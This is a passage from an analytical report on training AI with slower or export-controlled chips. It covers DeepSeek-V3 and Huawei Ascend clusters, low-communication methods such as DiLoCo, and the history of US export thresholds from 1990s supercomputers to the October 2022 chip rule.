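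DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000. If DeepSeek had used all 16,384 with the same batch and pipeline, the idle time would have stayed at about 2 seconds per step, while the rest of the step would have shrunk from about 18 seconds to just over 2, leaving the chips idle almost half the time. DeepSeek could have reduced this idle time by dividing the work differently, but V3 does not show that the same methods would work as well on a cluster of that size.

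Network design matters for slicing because a cluster of many slow chips needs many connections. DeepSeek built eight separate networks, each linking one chip from every server. Each network needs only two layers of switches, even with 16,384 chips in the cluster. Using a published cost model, Zhao and colleagues estimate $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network that reaches 65,536 chips. In their tests on 2,048 chips, V3 trained equally fast on the new design and on a standard network.

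### What the 2.788 million chip-hours leave out

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours: 2.664 million for the main training, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the reported training cost excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. One of the 8-bit experiments trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens, with one run in each number format being compared. By DeepSeek's figures for operations per token, each run would take about 4% as much computation as V3's main training. V3 also learned from the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the cost table has no entry for developing them.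 The total is based on an assumed rent rather than what DeepSeek paid for its cluster, and it excludes salaries.

The reported chip-hours may also leave out time lost to breakdowns. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly the 2.664 million chip-hours reported for the main training. The total therefore seems to have been calculated from the training speed rather than recorded from the cluster's actual use. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have about one failure a day. If saving a checkpoint took one minute and restarting took ten, the cluster would lose only about 4% of its time.

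V3 cost less to train than earlier large models mostly because of its design. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 needs 250 billion operations per token in training, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so V3 needed about a tenth of the computation. A developer with H100s could have made the same saving, so V3's low training cost is weak evidence that chips with slower links are cheap to train on.

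### CloudMatrix 384: slower chips in a larger domain

Huawei's approach is closer to slicing in the strict sense. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up domain, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 much faster chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, estimates that an Ascend has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's chip, but that the full Huawei system reaches about 300 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 180 for the NVL72. (One PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s.)

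| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak throughput, 16-bit (PFLOP/s) | about 300 | about 180 | 1.7 |
| Peak throughput per chip (PFLOP/s) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Power | about 559 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per chip, including shared equipment | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW | 0.72 |

Huawei's own figures give roughly the same throughput. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, gives results per chip and per unit of peak speed, which together imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip. If 16-bit arithmetic is half as fast, 384 chips have a peak of about 290 PFLOP/s.

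The energy penalty is the ratio of power to throughput for the two systems:

energy penalty = (559 ÷ 300) ÷ (145 ÷ 180) ≈ 2.3

At equal utilisation, the Huawei system would thus need about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same calculation. Patel and colleagues put the power ratio at 4.1 instead of 3.9, and the energy penalty at 2.5 in their text but 2.6 in their subtitle. All of these figures are estimates from specifications rather than measurements of a training run. If the Ascends reached 30% utilisation and Nvidia's chips 40%, the penalty would rise from 2.3 to 3.1.

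In the cost breakdown that IFP used for a cluster of Nvidia B300s, energy makes up 10% of the total, so multiplying energy costs by 2.3 would raise the cost of the cluster by 13% if everything else cost the same. Patel and colleagues consider the extra power a drawback but not a limiting factor for China, which has expanded its electricity supply much faster than the United States has.

The links between chips are the more unusual part of the design. Zuo and colleagues describe 48 servers in 12 racks, with eight Ascends and seven switch chips in each server. Another four racks hold 112 switch chips that connect the servers, so CloudMatrix has 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators. According to Huawei, a chip has less than 3% less bandwidth to other servers than within its own, and the delay is less than a millionth of a second longer. An H100 in a standard eight-chip server loses almost 90%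 of its bandwidth when it sends data to another server.

This gives Huawei the large domain that slower chips need, but it requires a large amount of optical equipment. Copper cables work only over short distances, so the system uses optical transceivers. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 of them, or 18 per Ascend, most of them in the scale-up network. Nvidia announced a comparable optical design for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because, according to SemiAnalysis, it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

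Zuo and colleagues tested CloudMatrix by serving a trained model, DeepSeek-R1. Each chip generated more tokens per second, relative to its peak speed, than H100s and H800s did in published results. This is a good sign for the network, since the test spread the model's experts over 320 processor dies. The test does not measure training speed, because training also requires a backward pass, exchanging gradients and keeping every chip working for weeks.

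### Huawei's Pangu training runs

The best published evidence on training with Ascends comes from Huawei, which sells the chips and so has an interest in reporting good results. Both of its reports describe clusters with much slower links between servers than within them, so their utilisation figures are a poor guide to utilisation in CloudMatrix's large domain of fast-linked chips.

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, describes a dense model (all its parameters are used for every token) with 135 billion parameters. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Each server held eight chips, and each chip had a 200-gigabit link to other servers, half the speed of an H100's. By the standard formula, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's training. Assuming a peak of 350 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about a third of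 the H100's, the run would have taken about 12 weeks at the utilisation Huawei reports.

That utilisation was over 52%, which is higher than many results on H100s. Huawei first had to reduce the idle time that a large cluster creates in a pipeline. It divided the model into eight stages and ran 128 copies, which left only 16 text sequences per copy from a batch of 2,048. The pipeline formula gives an idle share of 30% for this setup, which matches the figure Huawei reports. Huawei cut this to 6.8%, also as the formula predicts, by interleaving six blocks of layers on each chip. With this schedule and work balanced between the stages, utilisation was about 43%.

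The rest of the improvement came mostly from software. Huawei combined small operations so that chips read and wrote memory less often. It also split matrix multiplications and their communication into pieces, so that a chip could send one piece while it calculated the next. The result is plausible because a dense model has regular traffic and, as the comparison of Nvidia's A100 and H100 showed, a slower chip is easier to keep busy.

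A mixture-of-experts model was harder to train efficiently. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), another report from the Pangu team, describes a model close to DeepSeek-V3 in size. It has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token. Huawei chose the model's proportions by simulating about 10,000 possible designs on Ascend hardware. Training reached 30.0% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9% in an earlier version on about 4,000.

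Huawei broke down the improvement by cause. Each percentage below is the gain over the previous stage, calculated from Huawei's cumulative figures.

| Change | Gain in utilisation |
|---|---|
| Recomputing or moving less data to save memory | 16% |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 11% |
| Reducing delays caused by the servers' ordinary processors | 16% |
| Combining small operations | 6% |

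Links between chips were thus only one of several problems. The ordinary processors (CPUs) that send instructions to the Ascends were sometimes too slow, and because this happened on different servers at different times, the whole cluster kept waiting. These delays are unrelated to the Ascend's peak throughput or its links, so an export rule based on either would not capture them.

Huawei handles expert traffic in a similar way to DeepSeek. Chips in matching positions first exchange tokens between servers, then the chips within each server distribute the tokens among themselves over their faster links. Huawei reports that 95% of the communication from tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism ran at the same time as arithmetic.

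The two models are similar enough for a rough comparison of the chips. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed about 3.16 million tokens per second, or 1,540 per chip. Huawei's 6,000 Ascends processed 1.46 million, or 243 per chip. Pangu uses slightly more parameters per token, and after an adjustment for that, one H800 did the work of about six Ascends.

If an Ascend has about a third of the H800's 16-bit peak, peak speed accounts for a factor of three, leaving a factor of two. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic probably explains much of the rest, since Ascends of that generation lack the 8-bit floating-point format it used. Differences in software and text length may also matter. The factor of six is more useful to a buyer than the utilisation figures because it reflects everything that slowed the Ascends in practice, but it compares two companies' own reports on two different models.

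### Which other developers have trained on Chinese chips?

Huawei's engineers could adapt the model, the software and the cluster to one another, but outside developers have had more trouble. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips and had failed to complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed unstable operation, software inferior to Nvidia's and slower links between chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascends to run the finished model.

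These reasons fit difficulties that Huawei itself reported. A developer who started at Pangu Ultra MoE's original utilisation of 18.9% would need about 1.6 times as many chips as one who had reached 30%. Instability is a separate problem because a run that keeps crashing may never finish, however many chips it uses. The *Financial Times* also linked the failed training to a delay in R2's launch, which was planned for May 2025, so the attempt took place around the time of Huawei's Pangu reports or earlier. Together, the two accounts suggest that Ascends could train a large model in early 2025, but only with expertise that few companies had.

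Some other Chinese developers say they have succeeded in training models on Huawei chips. iFlytek, a speech and language technology company, says it trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware. Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascends. GLM-Image is much smaller than either Pangu model. These announcements are evidence that a training run finished, but they contain little information about how many chips or failed attempts it took.

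Promotional claims are even harder to assess. *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026), a short item from the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, describes Huawei's 384-chip system as the only Chinese supernode to have trained a state-of-the-art model, but does not name the model or give a benchmark.

Models described as "trained on domestic chips" may also have relied on foreign manufacturing. Patel and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the processor dies in most Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which Huawei designed.

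As of September 2026, Huawei expected many Chinese developers to begin training on its new training chip, the Ascend 950DT, in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The company said that tests of the chip had gone well, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

### What Huawei has announced and what it has shown

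Huawei says it has deployed many CloudMatrix-type systems. TMTPost reported more than 750 in July 2026. Two months later, TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported Huawei's claim of more than 1,000. At 384 chips each, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000 Ascends, with about the same rated 16-bit throughput as 120,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. But customers in more than 20 industries use these systems, so the total is not a measure of how many Ascends any one developer can use for a single training run.

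The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed to be much larger. In September 2025, Huawei announced that it would have up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips and a rated 8-bit throughput of 8 EFLOP/s, or 8,000 PFLOP/s. Huawei first showed a working system, with 1,024 chips, at an AI conference in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei says Atlas 950 systems are already in large-scale commercial use but hasn't explained which versions, and Huawei's website does not list the 8,192-chip configuration.

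At about one PFLOP/s per chip, the system on display had a rated 8-bit throughput of roughly 1,000 PFLOP/s, less than the 1,260 PFLOP/s rating of a single Nvidia rack of 72 Rubin chips. The full Atlas 950 would far exceed one rack, but only if Huawei can keep a domain eight times larger working reliably. Huawei's success with 384 chips makes it more credible that it can, but does not prove it.

Huawei's chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's in speed. One GB200 has 3.2 times the 16-bit throughput of an Ascend 910C, while one Rubin has about 17 times the 8-bit throughput of an Ascend 950DT. The two ratios use different number formats, so they do not measure a trend precisely. But to match Rubin clusters in 8-bit training with the 950DT, Chinese developers will need many more chips to replace each Rubin than CloudMatrix needed to replace each GB200.

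Huawei has moved the Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, and it should double the 8-bit speed of the 950DT. TechNode reports that a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips would match the largest Atlas 950 at 8 EFLOP/s. Doing the same work with half as many chips should reduce both traffic between chips and breakdowns.

To connect the chips in this system, Huawei places the optical components next to the processors, so that 5,500 units replace 40,000 separate optical modules. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kW, or over 130 watts per chip, and keeps the system available 99.8% of the time. The claimed power saving is about as much as a whole CloudMatrix 384 uses, which indicates how much of the electricity in a very large domain can go to communication. No customer has tested these claims in a published training run.

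The table brings the main figures together. Throughput is the rated peak, and the utilisation figures for V3 use the 16-bit peak.

| System or training run | Chips | Total throughput | Power | Utilisation in training | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | about 2,000 PFLOP/s (16-bit) | – | 39% or 44% | Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 Ascend 910Cs | about 300 PFLOP/s (16-bit) | about 559 kW | – | Analysts' estimates |
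| GB200 NVL72 | 72 Nvidia GB200s | about 180 PFLOP/s (16-bit) | about 145 kW | – | Analysts' estimates |
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascends | – | – | over 52% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascends | – | – | 30% | Huawei |
| Atlas 950, shown in July 2026 | 1,024 Ascend 950s | about 1,000 PFLOP/s (8-bit) | – | – | Calculated from Huawei's rating per chip |
| Atlas 950, announced maximum | 8,192 Ascend 950DTs | 8,000 PFLOP/s (8-bit) | – | – | Huawei |
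| Ascend 960 supernode, announced | 4,096 Ascend 960s | 8,000 PFLOP/s (8-bit) | – | – | Huawei |

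## Which kinds of training can run over slow links?

Huawei makes up for slow chips with more and faster links. Other developers have instead changed the training method so that it needs less communication. In low-communication training, groups of chips work separately for many steps before synchronising, rather than combining their gradients at every step, so a slow link between the groups may be enough.

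Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, outside contributors supply the chips and no central body is in charge, although no project had fully achieved this when they wrote.

### How DiLoCo works

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later ones build on. Every group of chips starts with the same weights (the model's parameters) and trains its own copy of the model on its own text for H steps. During these steps, chips within a group exchange gradients as usual, but the groups exchange nothing. Each group then subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the groups average these differences. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, applies the average to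 the old weights, and all groups start the next round from the result.

Suppose a weight is 10.0 at the start of a round, and two groups end the round with 9.0 and 9.4. The weight fell by an average of 0.8, so simple averaging would give a new weight of 9.2. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds had also lowered the weight, it would fall further. Nesterov momentum worked better than simple averaging in the researchers' tests.

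The differences contain one number per parameter, like an ordinary gradient, so a single exchange moves as much data as before. But it happens once every H steps, which cuts the average traffic between groups by a factor of H. If the exchange can run in the background, the earlier formula for data parallelism becomes

link speed needed per group ≈ (2/3) × F ÷ (b × H)

Here F is the cluster's total useful speed and b is the global batch. For a cluster as fast as 25,000 H100s and a batch of 36 million tokens, each group would need 185 GB per second if it synchronised at every step. If it synchronised every 100 steps (H = 100), it would need 1.85 GB per second, or about 15 gigabits per second. The whole group, perhaps thousands of chips, would share that link, whereas a single H100 normally has a 400-gigabit link of its own.

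In the original version of DiLoCo, however, the groups stop and wait while all the weights cross the link at once. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training a model with 405 billion parameters in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required a link speed of 324 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism and 34 with DiLoCo at H = 100. DiLoCo therefore reduced the required link speed only about tenfold, even though it reduced traffic a hundredfold.

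*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the waiting. The groups synchronise a few layers at a time, continue training during the exchange, and send each difference as a 4-bit number. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, the chips could compute 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second to do the same. The simulations did not model the links inside each group. In real training runs with two groups and models of up to 4 billion parameters, quality was similar to that of data parallelism.

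### What the groups lose by training apart

The copies diverge between exchanges, so averaging them gives a poorer update than computing one jointly. The 2023 experiments show this trade-off in the perplexity of a model with 150 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Method | Data and compute | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
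| Data parallelism, batch eight times larger | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight groups, H = 500 | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One group, eight times as many updates | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than training with the larger batch, but worse than a single group that used the same data and took eight times as long. Going from 8 to 64 groups took eight times as much text and computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

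Charles and colleagues then tested how the drop in quality changes with model size. They synchronised every 30 steps and kept the total amount of text fixed, however many groups shared it. The table gives the difference in loss (prediction error on text the model had not seen) compared with data parallelism.

| Parameters | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
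| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Loss falls very slowly as training compute grows, so by the researchers' own fitted law, ordinary training would need about 25% more compute to make up a difference of 1.1%. The trend with model size is encouraging up to 2.4 billion parameters but less clear beyond that, because the gap for four groups was no smaller at 10 billion. At that size, the researchers predicted the best settings instead of searching for them.

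Some of DiLoCo's good results are also unrelated to saving communication, because its outer optimiser lowered the loss at every model size even with a single group. The penalty for splitting training into groups is therefore larger when measured against single-group DiLoCo than against ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one group to eight multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, and that going to 10,000 groups would multiply it by 6, though it describes the second figure as a naive extrapolation.

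Studies disagree about how rarely groups can synchronise. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerated long intervals better, in tests of up to 300 steps between synchronisations. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), an interval of 1,000 steps had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model was trained on a different dataset, which may explain part of the difference. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the loss of quality from more groups and longer intervals as the method's central limitation.

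DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the memory each group needs, because each must still hold and train a complete copy of the model. It needs extra memory for the outer optimiser, which uses the old weights and its own running average. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at two thirds of what data parallelism needs for weights and optimiser values. Streaming DiLoCo can keep nearly all of this extra data in the servers' ordinary memory, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs only about 2% more memory on the chips.

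### Groups that do not wait for one another

If one group is slower than the others or breaks down, ordinary DiLoCo has to wait for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version that avoids this. A coordinating program collects weights from whichever groups are ready and gives more influence to groups that have processed more text. It can proceed with only one group, but waits briefly for others when this causes no idle time. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained this way across eight groups scored about as well as models from ordinary training.

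This version matters for slicing because more chips mean more breakdowns. The Google researchers simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year. With 1.2 million chips, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed part. Training in eight separate groups raised this to 88%. As a rule of thumb, training in M groups can tolerate M times as many chips as training in one. At least in the simulation, a builder who replaced each fast chip with four slow ones could therefore offset the extra failures by using four groups.

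The researchers also mixed chip generations in one run. Four groups used TPU v5p chips and four used another type (v5e in the paper's text, v6e in its results table). They adjusted the number of chips per group to allow for differences in memory, and the slowest group was still 18% slower than the fastest. They added a further 10% variation in speed.

When every group waited for all the others, the cluster did useful work 84% of the time and the model averaged 54.4% on text benchmarks. With no waiting, useful time rose to 100% but the score fell to 51.4%. With the brief wait, useful time was also 100% and the score was 55.3%. The model had only 2 billion parameters and the groups ran at fairly similar speeds, so the test is weak evidence about chips four or ten times slower. It does support using old chips alongside new ones, and it suggests that a group can compensate for weaker chips by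 having more of them.

### The largest runs over the internet

Several start-ups have trained models on chips connected by the public internet. The compute figures below use the standard formula.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Share of time computing | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 82% | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | – | 2.9 × 10²³ |
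| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 B200s | 94.5% | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | – | 2.6 × 10²² |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run with the most compute in the table. Anyone with a server of eight B200s could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each update. They trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent 70 seconds synchronising. To keep synchronisation this short, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 differences, in 2-bit form, which made the exchange 146 times smaller. They saved the rest for later rounds.

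The 94.5% is the share of time spent computing, not utilisation. Based on the batch size and timing that Lidin and colleagues report, each B200 averaged roughly 500 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifth of the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's similar GB200. The claim about ordinary internet connections also needs some care, because the reported figures don't seem to match. With these settings an update is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds takes over 4 gigabits per second, but the paper gives a limit of 500 megabits per second per node. The numbers would fit if the limit applied to each chip rather than each server.

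Covenant-72B did about as well as centrally trained models of similar size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

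These runs still use far less compute than frontier runs. Epoch AI estimated that the largest at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B is in the same range. Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt data centre could support an even larger training run than Grok 4's, with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over 6,000 times Covenant-72B's total. Microsoft's Atlanta site, which Epoch AI estimates can deliver 3 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, could do all the computation used to train Covenant-72B in under half an hour.

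Compute for decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the limit is now how many chips volunteers and small firms can gather. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, less than the 405-billion-parameter example needs.

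In Pluralis-8B, unlike in DiLoCo, each contributor held only some of the model's layers and passed activations over the internet, so a consumer card did not need to hold a whole copy (*Agora*, 2026). The loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run. But training took 40 days, and its average speed works out at about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly what 19 H100s would deliver at 40% utilisation. That is little computing for a group of 330 contributors, though not all of them were active throughout, so the figure doesn't give the efficiency of a single card.

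### Why reinforcement learning is different

The runs above are examples of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Only the update requires gradients, so other chips can write answers independently, as long as they regularly receive new weights and send back their answers and scores.

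The chips that write answers send little data and receive a moderate amount. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up some tens of kilobytes. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB in 16-bit numbers, and sending them over a one-gigabit link takes about nine minutes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the chips keep writing with weights that are two to five updates old while the new weights arrive. These chips also need much less memory than chips used for training, since storing the weights takes 2 bytes per parameter and training takes 16.

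Kryś and colleagues write that forward passes can outnumber backward passes by 1,000 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference in arithmetic. A model writes one token per pass, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 small passes, but the update can process the whole answer in one. Epoch AI points out that the update needs about twice as many operations per token as the writing. Writing still takes more chip time, because the chip must load the weights from memory again for each new token and its arithmetic units are often idle.

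A slow chip with fast memory is therefore better suited to this work than you would expect from its peak throughput. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the 8-bit peak of an H100 but about 20% more memory bandwidth, according to the makers' figures. If bandwidth were the only limit, it would generate text faster than the H100. In practice, a chip generates many answers at once, which makes arithmetic speed matter more, so the 950DT would probably run somewhere between half the H100's speed and 20% faster.

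Prime Intellect tested remote generation in its INTELLECT-2 run. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes generated answers for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the training nodes. The ratio was that high partly because the run discarded groups of answers that all received the same score, since the model could learn nothing from them. Up to four fifths of the computation could therefore run on loosely connected machines. It is less clear that the model improved. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to the remote hardware. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

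### Slow chips or distant chips?

Most of these methods solve a problem of distance. Whether they also help a buyer of slow chips depends on which traffic they reduce.

| Method | Many slow chips in one building | Chips at distant sites |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo | Little help, because traffic inside each group remains | Useful if each site can hold and train a whole copy |
| Groups that do not wait | Useful against breakdowns and for mixing old and new chips | Useful |
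| Splitting the model over the internet | Useful for chips with little memory, so far only in small runs | Useful, also so far only in small runs |
| Remote generation for reinforcement learning | Useful if memory is large and fast enough | Useful |

If the earlier cluster of 25,000 fast chips were divided into eight groups, each would have 3,125 chips. With chips a quarter as fast, a builder could match the speed of each group by putting 12,500 chips in it, but tensor and pipeline parallelism would then have to work across four times as many chips. Larger scale-up domains address that difficulty, but DiLoCo doesn't. Alternatively, the builder could keep 3,125 chips in each group and use 32 groups. Epoch AI estimates that training with eight times as many groups takes 1.5 times as much compute, which implies that four times as many would need about 30% more compute for the same result.

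The case is stronger for training across distant sites. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google have already used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, and they expect electricity shortages at single sites to make this more common. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Developers with the fastest chips have as much reason as anyone else to spread training across sites.

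### What this changes for governance

Much thinking on AI regulation assumes that large training runs happen in a few large data centres, which are easy to find and belong to a few companies. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training weakens this assumption. More groups could train capable models, rules based on how much compute one site or provider supplies would be harder to apply, and there might be no one able to shut down a run without a central operator. They also see benefits, such as allowing training on private data that its owners would not hand over and making power less concentrated in large companies.

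Kryś and colleagues conclude that computing power still matters. The new methods change where the chips can be, but a training run still needs at least as many of them, and more if it has to make up for lost quality. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement. The researchers therefore expect export controls to stay relevant, and suggest that the controls could also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the bandwidth and delay of chip memory. The technical evidence partly supports both suggestions, since DiLoCo still relies on fast links within each group of chips and generating answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

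## How have export rules for single chips dealt with chips used in large numbers?

In the 1990s, the United States limited supercomputer exports by the performance of each machine, but buyers could get more performance than the limit allowed by connecting ordinary computers. The first AI chip rule, in October 2022, again set limits for each item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has since changed those limits several times, partly because buyers can use weaker chips in larger numbers.

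### Supercomputer controls in the 1990s

The old limits were set in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, a measure of peak throughput. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) studied which computers the government could still control. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the study concluded that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become less and less effective. President Clinton based much of his new policy on it. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence only for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000.

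A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), set out three conditions for effective controls. Important security problems must require high-performance computers, countries of concern must be capable of working on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found it increasingly difficult to name applications that strongly met all three conditions, but still considered controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

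Clusters undermined the third condition. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it covered individual machines and could not stop buyers from linking many uncontrolled ones. By 1999, engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Even after it rose in August 2000, the limit for China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers were about to sell ordinary four-processor computers rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, three of which would on paper match the best of these clusters.

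GAO compared peak performance rather than useful work. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. MTOPS was also a poor measure of actual performance, because it depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and left out memory delays and the links between processors. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

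GAO listed twelve alternatives, none of which had been fully assessed. One was to count processors, so that the government would not have to revise the limit whenever processors improved, but experts could not agree on what counted as one processor. Another was to rate a computer by the largest number of processors it could hold, which would have dealt with buyers who added processors after delivery but not with those who linked whole computers.

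A third option was to raise the limit to the level that clusters could reach. The limit later passed that level, rising from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The new limit was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. Raising the limit meant giving up some control over military uses. In a 1998 study for the government, 172 military applications ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 used machines above 20,000 MTOPS, the limit before August 2000.

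By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, as GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports. The new measure describes the combined performance of several processors in a computer. It improved the rating of each computer but could not stop buyers from linking several computers after delivery.

### October 2022: fast arithmetic combined with fast links

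Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB per second, adding both directions together. The score was almost the same as today's total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 (312 trillion 16-bit operations per second) and a link speed of exactly 600 GB per second.

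Within months, Nvidia was selling versions of its chips with the same arithmetic speed and slower links.

| Chip | Performance score | Links, both directions | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | No |

The rule therefore controlled how fast powerful chips could exchange data within a server. It did not restrict their arithmetic speed, their memory or the number of chips in a cluster. The H800 needed no licence, even though it scored more than three times the performance threshold.

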